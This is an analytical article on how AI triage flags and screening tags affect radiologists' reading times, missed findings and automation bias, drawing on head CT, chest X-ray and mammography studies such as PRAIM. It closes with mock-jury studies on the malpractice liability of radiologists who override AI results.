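In the teleradiology evaluation, falsely flagged scans took a median of 8 minutes 7 seconds to interpret, compared with 6 minutes 53 seconds for clean scans without a flag. This fits a complaint by Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to sort true findings from false ones. The longer reading time also suggests that these teleradiologists did not simply ignore flags, whatever they thought of them.

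The flag may not have caused the whole delay. The software tended to raise false alarms on scans with artefacts, old strokes or signs of surgery, and such scans take longer to read anyway. Running the software on the 49,007 clean scans from before its introduction would show how long radiologists took to read the ones it would have flagged.

There is no sign that radiologists hurried through unflagged scans. They took an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds on clean scans without a flag, slightly longer than on clean scans before the software arrived (8 minutes 25 seconds). False reassurance could still have made a few radiologists quicker, or shortened the search by several seconds without visibly changing the total time, which includes writing the report.

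Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, made a better comparison at a Korean hospital. Eleven radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays over four months, with the AI results displayed for two months and hidden for the other two. The software analysed every X-ray throughout, so the researchers could compare similar results with and without the display:

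| AI result | Hidden from the radiologist | Visible to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| No abnormality | 13.1 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Some abnormality | 18.4 seconds | 18.6 seconds |

Radiologists spent about 17% less time on an X-ray when they could see that the software had found nothing. This is at least close to the behaviour that only four teleradiologists admitted to. Shin and colleagues suggest that the negative result gave radiologists the confidence to decide faster. They did not measure accuracy, so the radiologists may have skipped unnecessary checks or the part of the search that would have found a small tumour.

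The comparison is also imperfect because fewer X-rays were abnormal in the months with visible results (37%, compared with 45%), and the worklist displayed the AI's scores, so radiologists may have picked easier cases. At health screening centres, by contrast, *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* found that the overall median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds after radiologists began using AI.

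Mansuri, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) found in *Report Interpretation Times for Radiology Residents and Attendings Before and After Deployment* that senior radiologists at Emory University took a median of 183 seconds to interpret a head CT after triage software was introduced, down from 194. Residents also became about 11 seconds faster. The researchers planned to separate scans with bleeds from those without, but had not yet done so. The time saved would be more concerning if it came mostly from unflagged scans.

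Scrolling records would be more informative than total reading time. A head CT is a stack of images, and viewing software could log how long each one stays on the screen. Researchers could then see whether radiologists hurry through particular parts of an unflagged scan, or go straight to the flagged image in a flagged scan and skip the rest. Eye tracking can also distinguish a bleed that nobody looked at from one that a radiologist saw and dismissed.

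The eye-tracking results so far are mixed. With AI, mammogram readers in Gommers, Verboom and colleagues' *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* looked at less of the breast. Boxes led the three chest X-ray readers to cover about 10 percentage points more of the lungs, but that analysis included only images with a correctly marked tumour. Taib's readers looked at false marks in slightly shorter pauses, while Hall quotes the researchers as finding no change for true marks. This is some evidence against the idea that readers trust all marks too little, although these readers had little previous experience with AI and so hadn't been worn down by months of false alarms.

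### Flags that arrive after dictation

In seven survey comments, teleradiologists complained that AI results came late or were unavailable when they were dictating. A flag that arrives after dictation cannot have anchored the first reading. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish software used before the radiologist's interpretation from software used afterwards as a check. A delay can unintentionally turn a triage flag into a check.

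A flag that arrives after the radiologist has reported no bleed may lead them to reopen the scan and catch one they missed, but most such flags will be false. If radiologists reading first would miss 5% of the bleeds that CINA flags, they would miss about 60 in the evaluation, which also had 4,464 false flags. Only about one in 75 of the flags that contradicted their reports would reveal a real miss. A late flag can also persuade a radiologist to change a correct report, since readers in the Milan mammography experiment often moved towards wrong advice even after recording their own opinion.

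The software returned an error on 3,383 scans in the evaluation, or 5.5%. If bleeds were as common on those scans as on the others, about 91 of them showed a bleed, and a radiologist could have mistaken the missing result for a negative one.

A late flag can also leave a permanent record in the patient's file that contradicts the radiologist's report. One respondent worried that the software "could potentially 'frame' me". If a radiologist signs a report of no bleeding and the flag appears ten minutes later, someone investigating a missed bleed may assume the radiologist saw the flag and overrode it. The mock-jury studies described later test how jurors judge such disagreements.

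Hospitals could avoid this confusion by recording when each result arrived and when the radiologist first opened it. Researchers could also use these records to compare unaided reports, dictated before any result was available, with reports the same radiologists dictated in the same weeks after the result arrived. The comparison would be valid only if the delays came from something like a network fault and not from the difficulty of the scan.

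## Normal tags and delayed alerts in German breast screening

In German breast screening, the software delayed one of its messages by design, whereas flags reached the teleradiologists after dictation only when something had gone wrong. The PRAIM study followed 463,094 women who attended screening at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues published the results in 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The 119 radiologists could use software from Vara, a Berlin company listed among the paper's affiliations. It showed them one message before they opened a mammogram and another only after they had formed an opinion.

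Two radiologists read every mammogram independently in this programme. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

### One message before the reading, one after it

Vara's software uses two AI models, one tuned to miss very little and the other to raise few false alarms. A radiologist using it goes through these steps:

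1. The worklist shows a "normal" tag on scans that the first model considers highly unsuspicious. The radiologist sees it before opening the scan.
2. The radiologist reads the images with no marks on them.
3. If the radiologist calls the scan unsuspicious but the second model rates it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert appears and shows the suspected location. The radiologist then accepts or rejects the suggestion.

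The radiologist therefore sees any normal tag before making a first judgement, and any alert only afterwards. In the group read with AI, 59.4% of scans had a normal tag and 1.5% were suspicious enough for an alert. The other 39% fell into neither category.

A radiologist who opens a scan without a normal tag already knows that it belongs to the riskier group. Across the whole study, radiologists found cancer in about one in 70 women without a tag and one in 5,800 women with one.

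### More cancers, about the same number of recalls

Eisemann and colleagues put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her readers submitted the report from Vara's viewer. For 59% of these women, only one reader did. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the results were:

| | With AI | Without AI | Relative difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7 to +30.8) |
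| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5 to +1.7) |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% | +20.5% (+6.2 to +32.9) |

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance.

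The alert probably accounts for much of the gain. The software displayed it on 2,233 of the 3,959 scans that qualified, because it stays hidden when the radiologist has already called the scan suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the displayed alerts (48%) and dismissed 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one displayed alert in 11 therefore revealed a cancer, which is a good yield given that a radiologist had just read the scan without calling it suspicious.

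Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is true of a given cancer only if the woman's other reader also judged the scan normal, and the published counts don't separate those cases. It is also unclear how many of the dismissed alerts were right. The researchers planned to check this against cancers that emerge over the following two to three years.

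The study also doesn't test the effect of the alert's timing, because no group saw the same alerts before reading. Eisemann and colleagues argue, plausibly, that delaying the alert until the radiologist has given an opinion limits automation bias.

### Radiologists who chose their scans

Radiologists decided whether to use Vara's viewer for each scan, and some decided after seeing the tag. They read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer, which listed them separately for fast reading, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images together for much of the study, and because colleagues at a consensus conference could not easily see annotations made in a different program.

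This habit moved healthy women into the AI group and women with cancer into the control group, so Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis. They instead used overlap weighting, which starts from the probability *e* that a particular pair of readers would use AI on a scan with a particular tag status. A scan read with AI gets a weight of 1 − *e*, and a scan read without AI gets a weight of *e*.

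Suppose a pair of readers has 100 tagged and 100 untagged scans, and uses AI on 90 of the first and 30 of the second:

| | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged scans | 90 | 10 |
| Untagged scans | 30 | 70 |
| Share tagged | 75% | 12.5% |
| Tagged scans after weighting | 90 × 0.1 = 9 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 |
| Untagged scans after weighting | 30 × 0.7 = 21 | 70 × 0.3 = 21 |
| Share tagged after weighting | 30% | 30% |

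If 14 in every 1,000 untagged women had cancer and almost none of the tagged women did, the unweighted detection rate would be about 3.5 per 1,000 with AI and 12.3 without it, even if AI had no effect. Weighting removes that difference. It also gives little influence to readers who almost always or almost never used AI, because they provide no fair comparison between reading with and without it.

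The results depend heavily on the adjustment. Before weighting, the recall rate was clearly higher in the AI group (44.5 per 1,000, against 38.4), presumably because the readers who liked the software also tended to recall more women.

The weighting could balance only the factors the researchers included, and they classified scans only as tagged or untagged. A radiologist who opened an untagged scan, saw an obvious tumour and switched viewers before reporting it would still distort the result. There may also be a small bias in the other direction, because the AI group may have had slightly more visible cancers to find. Before weighting, the second model rated 3.7% of untagged scans highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. Weighting by reader pair may have corrected some of this difference.

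Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis, which looked for an effect where there should have been none. The difference was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to +11.6%. The radiologists' choices are therefore unlikely to explain the whole 17.6% gain, but a bias half that size could have gone undetected.

### Cancers behind a normal tag

The normal tag is the part of PRAIM most like a triage worklist, because the reader sees it first. Eisemann and colleagues write that labelling confident negatives "may exploit automation bias" and so reduce false recalls. It also risks reducing correct recalls.

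Their counts allow a rough check, since the software analysed the control group's mammograms too:

| Scans tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 12.9 | 23.3 |

Readers who used the AI viewer found cancer in scans tagged normal about half as often as the control group did. They found 20 cancers, and would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. The gap is consistent with false reassurance, but with only 45 cancers in total it could also be due to chance (p is about 0.06, ignoring differences between readers).

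The recall rates point less clearly in the same direction. Readers in the AI group recalled more women than the control group's readers did, but the difference was smaller among tagged women (13%) than among untagged women (24%, excluding recalls that followed an alert). The higher rate among tagged women hardly suggests that the tag made readers less cautious, but they did hold back a little on tagged scans relative to their own recall rate elsewhere.

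These results are not adjusted for which radiologist read which scans. Some readers in the control group had also seen the tag in the worklist before they changed viewers, and a radiologist who noticed something odd on a tagged scan may have changed viewers for that reason. The comparison justifies further study of the tag but is weak evidence that it caused misses.

Even if the figure of 16 lost cancers is accepted, it is small compared with the 204 found through the alert. If the second reader would have caught half of those 204 anyway, the gain would still be about six times the loss. The break-even rule is easy to satisfy when the software tags so few cancers as normal. But the count includes only detected cancers. A cancer that was tagged normal and missed by both readers would be found only later, and the published results required just 200 days of follow-up.

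Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal, 30 on one with no verdict and 99 on one that qualified for an alert. The mean was 39 seconds for tagged scans and 67 for the others. The researchers could not time the control group, so these figures don't show how much of the speed came from the tag, since a clean mammogram is quicker to read anyway. In Shin's chest X-ray study, showing a negative result cut reading time by only about 17%, compared with the 43% difference here.

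Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. Human reading of these scans looks nearly worthless, since it led to 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers. The tag could have contributed to that poor yield if readers trusted it and looked less carefully, though readers in the control group did not find many cancers in such scans either.

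### The prevalence effect

A normal tag can change a reading even if the radiologist doesn't think about the software. People miss things more often when those things are rare, a pattern known as the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in one in ten, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred.

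Specialists also miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists at a Boston hospital. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was an experiment, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in its normal work.

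The settings differed in more than prevalence, because one was a clinic and the other a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have improved reading in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Fatigue and interruptions could have worsened it. Still, the difference was in the same direction as in the laboratory experiments, where only prevalence changed.

Part of the effect is perfectly sensible. Let *p* be the share of women with cancer. A reader who wants to minimise total harm should recall a woman when the images are more typical of cancer than of healthy tissue by at least this factor:

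threshold = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (harm of a false recall / harm of a missed cancer)

Suppose that a missed cancer does 100 times as much harm as a false recall. At PRAIM's overall cancer detection rate, the recall threshold is then about 1.6. It falls to 0.7 on untagged scans and rises to 58 on tagged scans. A faint shadow that justifies a recall on an untagged scan may therefore fall far short of the threshold on a tagged one, where a reader is often right to ignore it.

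Kunar describes a second mechanism, in which people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. This is harder to defend than dismissing doubtful spots because of a higher threshold, since readers who stop early also miss tumours they would have recognised at once.

A measure called *d′* helps to tell the two apart. It adds the normal-distribution scores (z-scores) for sensitivity and specificity, and under the usual assumptions it stays the same when a reader only moves the threshold:

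*d′* = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

The error rates that Evans and colleagues report give a *d′* of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The radiologists were therefore somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic, as well as more reluctant to recall. A shorter search would predict this drop in discrimination, but 50 cancers are too few to be sure that it was real.

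Sorting a worklist creates these conditions. A radiologist who reads 100 normal-tagged mammograms a day would see a detectable cancer roughly once every 58 working days, while one who reads 100 untagged ones a day would see more than one daily. The same happens to a lesser degree with unflagged head CTs.

One proposed remedy is to insert fake cancers so that readers keep expecting to find something. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a simulated screening experiment, people found more targets this way, but their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%. The researchers judged that increase too large for screening.

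### The Swedish readers

The same influences had opposing effects in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), by Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand. Three radiologists double-read 758 old screening mammograms from Stockholm, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. They read them first without AI and then, after six weeks, with software that showed a score and marked suspicious areas from the start. Nobody told them how common cancer was in the set.

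| | Sensitivity | Specificity | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening, cancer rare | 61% | 98% | 2.4 |
| Study without AI, half with cancer | 81% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Study with AI, half with cancer | 75% | 86% | 1.8 |

AI lowered sensitivity by 6 percentage points (7% in relative terms) and raised specificity by 19 percentage points (28%). The mean time to a decision fell by 38%, from 21 seconds to 13.

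Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that positive calls increased from the original screening to the study because the readers gradually noticed how prevalent cancer was. This probably explains the increase, but it doesn't explain why the study readers were also much worse at separating the two groups. Their *d′*, calculated here from the paper's figures, was almost half that of the original readers. Unlike the original readers, they had no earlier mammograms, biopsy history or reported symptoms to consult.

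The software was set to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and it moved readers back towards that level. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift in threshold from an increase in mistakes of every kind. They suggest that screening programmes could use the shift deliberately to make readers more sensitive with high-risk women and less inclined to recall low-risk ones. PRAIM's normal tag is a practical example of the latter.

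The nudge still led readers to miss cancers. With AI, they missed 39 that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. Among the individual changes, 168 scans moved from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. Most were scans that the reader had rated only mildly suspicious, and about a third of the 168 were cancers. Readers rarely gave up a finding they had rated highly suspicious.

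The shorter reading time is hard to interpret because the AI session always came second, and people usually get faster at a task with practice. Practice explains the cancers missed with AI less well, because by the second session the readers had good reason to expect many cancers, which should have made them call more cases positive. Results from a set with 50% cancer can't be used to predict how the same display would affect reading in a clinic. Specificity was already 98% in the original screening, so AI could not have raised it by 19 points there.

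### Marks from the start, or a first opinion

The Swedish software showed its output throughout the reading, as did the software in the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues. Readers in that study missed many more of the cancers that the software left unmarked. This is the most worrying result for continuous output, although it concerns only the scans that the software gets wrong.

AI's effect on reading time varies. AuntMinnie reports that Taib's readers took a median of 34 seconds to read a mammogram with four or more prompts, nine seconds longer than for one with none. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that AI shortened reading time, but they cite an earlier study in which AI increased it from 63 to 72 seconds.

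A read-first display withholds the output until the reader has given an opinion. Kunar compared this with showing the output from the start, in people with no medical training who searched for tumours pasted into normal mammograms. One image in ten contained a tumour, and the computer's marks were sometimes wrong or missing. People missed fewer tumours overall when they searched first, and they did not raise more false alarms. In a separate experiment where the marks were optional, participants asked for them on only 34% of images. If a hospital makes the output optional, readers may often go without it.

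In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents read mammograms first without AI and then with its output. They changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings. Their sensitivity, measured against an expert panel rather than biopsies, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, and they agreed with the experts about negative scans as often as before. The study had no group that reread the mammograms without AI, so some of the gain might have come from the second look.

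The Milan experiment is less encouraging, since its radiologists followed wrong advice almost as often when they saw it after a first reading as when they saw it before one. Reading first may have done even worse than that comparison suggests. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, the rate for late advice counts correct first impressions that the radiologist then abandoned, while the rate for early advice can include errors the radiologist would have made without any advice. Pesapane, who led the study, still recommends an unaided first reading, a written record of it, and teaching based on cases where reader and software disagree.

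Read-first displays may also affect the reading before any mark appears. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers covered less of the image on their first search when they knew that computer marks would follow. They seemed to treat the software as a safety net, which is also what Vara calls its alert. If PRAIM's readers relied on the alert in the same way, their first reading was not truly unaided, and they would have found some of the 204 cancers by searching as usual. This cannot be checked because reading times for the control group are missing.

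### Speaking only on disagreement, or only when sure

Asking every reader to look twice at every scan takes a lot of time. If the second look took ten seconds, it would have added about 720 hours for one reader across PRAIM's AI group. An alert that appears only when the reader and the AI disagree adds far less. Scans that qualified for PRAIM's alert took about 69 seconds longer to read than scans with no verdict. If each of the 2,233 displayed alerts added that much time, the total would be about 43 hours. That estimate is probably too high, because suspicious scans take longer to read even without an alert.

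The drawback of a delayed alert is that it can prompt the radiologist to reconsider a dismissed cancer but not a false recall. In PRAIM, that was left to the normal tag and the consensus conference. The alert also can't help with cancers that the software misses, which is where false reassurance does harm. At best it avoids adding to those misses, because the radiologist gives an opinion before seeing whether the software raises an alert.

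Some designs state how reliable each output is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes one that Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues presented at the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 meeting. It sorts mammograms into three zones. Radiologists can rely on a positive AI result in one zone and on a negative result in another. In the third, the display suggests that they trust their own assessment.

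Readers had a mean sensitivity of 95% with this guidance (the article's summary line gives 93%), compared with 73.3% using standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and the area under the ROC curve did not differ significantly. A 33-point gain in sensitivity with no loss of specificity should also raise the area, so the study was probably too small to measure all three precisely.

The mammograms also differed greatly from those in routine screening. Without AI, only 66.4% of the scans that readers called negative were free of cancer, so readers missed a cancer in about a third of them. In routine screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, that share would be well under 1%. Bahl called for larger studies in more varied populations, and Hall gives no reading times. The display is promising because it addresses the right problem, which is output that is confident but wrong. It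 will help only if the software can identify which of its outputs are likely to be wrong, and a cancer in the "reliable negative" zone could be even easier to miss than one with no label.

A Dutch team also used the AI's confidence to divide the reading, letting the AI decide the cases it was sure about and leaving the rest to radiologists. Applied to more than 40,000 past examinations, this cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or detection, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). Automation bias can't affect a scan that no radiologist reads, but no radiologist can catch a cancer the AI misses on it either. US triage software is not allowed to remove scans from the queue in this way.

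### From screening to the emergency department

Hospitals could not simply use PRAIM's display to read head CTs, because breast screening has a second reader, who reduces the harm of a misleading tag. Suppose each reader independently misses 20% of the visible cancers, so together they miss 4%. If a tag raises one reader's miss rate to 40%, together they miss 8%. A radiologist reading alone would go from 20% to 40%, an increase five times as large. In most of PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two readers used the software's viewer, and the software did not show its results to the other. In this example, if the tag raised both readers' miss rates to 40%, together they would miss 16%. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so a second reader protects less than this example suggests.

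Replacing one reader with software would not give the same protection as two human readers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the final decisions were right in 80.8% of cases when AI gave the first opinion and 85.0% when a person did, although the second readers corrected the AI more readily than they corrected a person.

Prevalence also differs. PRAIM's readers found cancer in about six women per 1,000, while bleeds appear in 10% to 20% of head CTs at many hospitals. The prevalence effect should be smaller where radiologists see positive scans every day, even after sorting. Bleeds were much rarer in the Veterans Affairs network, so its prevalence was closer to that of screening.

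The design depends mostly on how urgently the scans need reading. A screening mammogram can safely wait until the afternoon, so the software can hold back its alert until the radiologist has finished. A triage flag that appears only after the radiologist has read the scan cannot bring the reading forward, which is the purpose of triage. A hospital could separate prioritizing scans from checking the radiologist's reading by letting the software reorder the list without a visible flag, as Geisinger did, and then show an alert only if the radiologist reports no bleed on a scan the software had flagged.

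The threshold for that alert would need to be set carefully. Suppose 1,000 head CTs include 100 bleeds, and radiologists miss 5% of the bleeds that the software detects. With the usual 90% sensitivity and specificity, they would see about 95 alerts, of which four or five would reveal a missed bleed. A stricter second setting, as in PRAIM, might detect only 60% of bleeds but wrongly flag just 1% of clean scans. The radiologists would then see about 12 alerts, of which three would reveal a missed bleed. The stricter setting would catch one or two fewer missed bleeds, but a quarter of its alerts would be right, instead of one in 21. The alert would also have to appear as soon as the radiologist signs the report, because an emergency doctor may rely on that report to send the patient home.

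## Mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrode a flag

When a radiologist reports no bleed on a scan that the software flagged, the hospital's computers may record the disagreement. If the patient did have a bleed and sues, a jury could see that record. Michael Bernstein, who led the experiment with false labels on chest X-rays, has since run two studies with colleagues on how jurors might react to such a record.

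### The same miss with and without AI

The first study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, had 1,334 participants, all US adults. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 read about one who missed lung cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, the lung cancer patient died after a delay in treatment. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

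Each participant read one of five randomly assigned versions. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient in each:

| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
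| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When jurors weren't told the AI's error rates, a correct AI result increased the share who sided against the radiologist for the miss by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13 or 14 for the cancer, compared with having no AI. When the AI also missed the abnormality, the radiologist did not clearly fare better than with no AI, since the six-point difference for the bleed could easily be chance (p = 0.33).

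Some of the extra blame is reasonable. With the round figures used earlier, a flag raises the chance of a bleed from 10% to 50%, so a radiologist who has seen one should look harder. But jurors also know how the case ended. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin as observing that once someone points out an abnormality, lay jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse the radiologist. If the software saved a preview image, the patient's lawyer could use it to show jurors the abnormality.

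The AI was also right in every version in which it disagreed with the radiologist. In a hospital, radiologists reject many false flags, and patients don't sue over those decisions because no bleed was missed. Jurors would therefore see only the overrides that went badly.

### What the error rates did

The disclosed error rates are realistic. If 10% of scans had a bleed, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have almost the same error rates. Half of its flags would be wrong, and 1.2% of the scans it didn't flag would have a bleed.

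In the bleed case, disclosure lowered the share of mock jurors siding with the patient by 24 percentage points when the AI had found the bleed and by 16 when it had missed it. In the cancer case, the drops were six and seven points. With roughly 136 people reading each version, either of those could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have considered one outcome more severe than the other.

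Bernstein told Brown University that people tend to think AI is "magic", and that learning of its mistakes makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. This explains the effect of the 50% figure well, but the effect of the 1% figure less well, because a 1% error rate makes the software seem very reliable. Participants may have reasoned instead that a bleed missed by such good software must have been hard to see. Testing a version with a 20% error rate for negative results could help show which explanation is right. The 20% figure should help the radiologist at least as much as the 1% figure if any reminder of imperfection helps, but less if jurors are impressed by the software's reliability.

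The 50% figure may even have made jurors too forgiving in the bleed case. There, participants who saw the figure judged the radiologist no more harshly than those who read about a case without AI. When only one scan in ten contains a bleed, a flag that is right half the time is still strong evidence of one, but some participants may have taken "wrong half the time" to mean that the flag was no better than a coin toss.

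In a real case, the two sides could argue about which error rate applies. The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common bleeds are, and in the Veterans Affairs network it was 79%. A patient's lawyer might prefer a manufacturer's test set in which most scans contained a bleed and fewer than one flag in ten would be wrong. A count of false flags at the radiologist's own hospital would therefore help the defence. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of both studies, says in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that simple figures such as false positive rates can strongly influence jurors.

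### One reading or two

In the second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the researchers varied how the radiologist had worked. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the head CT, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can worsen bleeding, and suffered permanent brain damage.

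Half of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI result. Of these, 106 out of 142 (75%) found that the radiologist had not met the duty of care. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it first without AI and again with it, reaching the same conclusion both times. In that group, 74 out of 140 (53%) found a breach. The difference is 22 points, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 33, so it is unlikely to be chance. (One paragraph of AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reverses the result, but the article's figures show the same direction as the preprint's.)

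The 75% is close to the 72.9% in the first study's version of the case, which makes both figures more credible. The 53% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist who used no AI. An unaided first reading therefore seems to have removed most of the penalty for contradicting the software.

The reason is less clear, because the radiologist in the second group both gave an opinion before seeing the flag and looked at the scan twice. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the flag in view both times, would have shown whether jurors were rewarding the independent opinion or the extra reading. Jurors may have thought that someone who checks twice is more careful. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but that description doesn't fit a radiologist who rejected the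 machine's result.

### From an online vignette to a courtroom

Participants in these studies each read a short description by themselves and answered a question. They did not hear experts argue over whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, and they did not deliberate. The percentages are therefore poor predictors of how often patients would win in court, but the differences between versions of the description are more informative.

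Deliberation could make those differences larger. Suppose that 12 jurors vote independently at the start, each as likely to side with the patient as the participants in the bleed case were. The chance that at least seven side with the patient is 56% without AI and 92% when the AI found the bleed. If initial majorities usually prevail, a moderate shift in individual opinion could change many verdicts. But expert testimony could shrink that shift before the jurors vote.

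Some evidence suggests that experts can show the same tendency. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by judges. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

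Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that participants judged doctors less favourably for rejecting advice to give the standard dose than for accepting it. However, a doctor who rejects that advice departs from standard care as well as from the AI. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the AI's part:

| Participants | Dose given | Rating when the AI agreed | Rating when the AI disagreed |
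|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German doctors | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |

US adults rated the doctor about 0.4 points lower when the AI disagreed, whichever dose the doctor gave. The German doctors were more lenient overall but also gave lower ratings when the AI disagreed, although the difference for the standard dose could be due to chance. The penalty is modest, since every average rating is above the middle of the scale. Choosing a dose is also quite different from finding a bleed. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found the same pattern as the US results in a study of 2,000 adults, so the pattern has persisted while public familiarity with AI has grown.

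*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, November 2026) takes its percentages from the 2025 *NEJM AI* study, so they add no new evidence about jurors. The article also cites separate work by Johns Hopkins researchers, who noted that people consistently hold doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

Real verdicts are scarce because most malpractice cases settle out of the public record and the rest take years, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The closest example is a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. According to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The case did not concern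 a radiologist who had overridden a flag, but triage software also leaves the interpretation to the radiologist, so its makers could try a similar argument.

### When agreeing is the safe choice

A radiologist who expects jurors to punish an override has a reason to go along with a flag, even a false one. This defensive agreement may lead the radiologist to report a possible bleed or recommend another scan despite thinking the scan is clean, because the flag is on record and could be right.

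Let *F* be the harm of an unnecessary repeat scan, *H* the harm to the patient of a missed bleed, and *L* the extra legal cost to the radiologist of missing one that the software flagged. A radiologist who weighs all three will order the scan when the chance of a bleed is above this threshold:

threshold = *F* / (*F* + *H* + *L*)

Suppose a missed bleed is 15 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan. If the radiologist ignores the legal cost of a miss, the threshold for ordering a repeat scan is a 1/16, or about 6%, chance of a bleed. In the earlier example, a flagged scan that looked clean after a careful reading had a 5% chance of containing a bleed, so the radiologist would not order a repeat. If the legal cost is equivalent to another ten unnecessary scans, the threshold falls to 1/26, or about 4%, and the radiologist would order one. The radiologist would also order repeats for most of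 the 90 false flags in every 1,000 scans, despite thinking each flag was probably false.

Grayson Baird, a co-author of both mock-jury studies, told Penn State Health News that patients then face anxiety and further tests. The harm could be more serious for a stroke patient. Doctors order the CT partly to rule out bleeding before they give t-PA, so a report of a possible bleed might make them withhold a treatment the patient needs.

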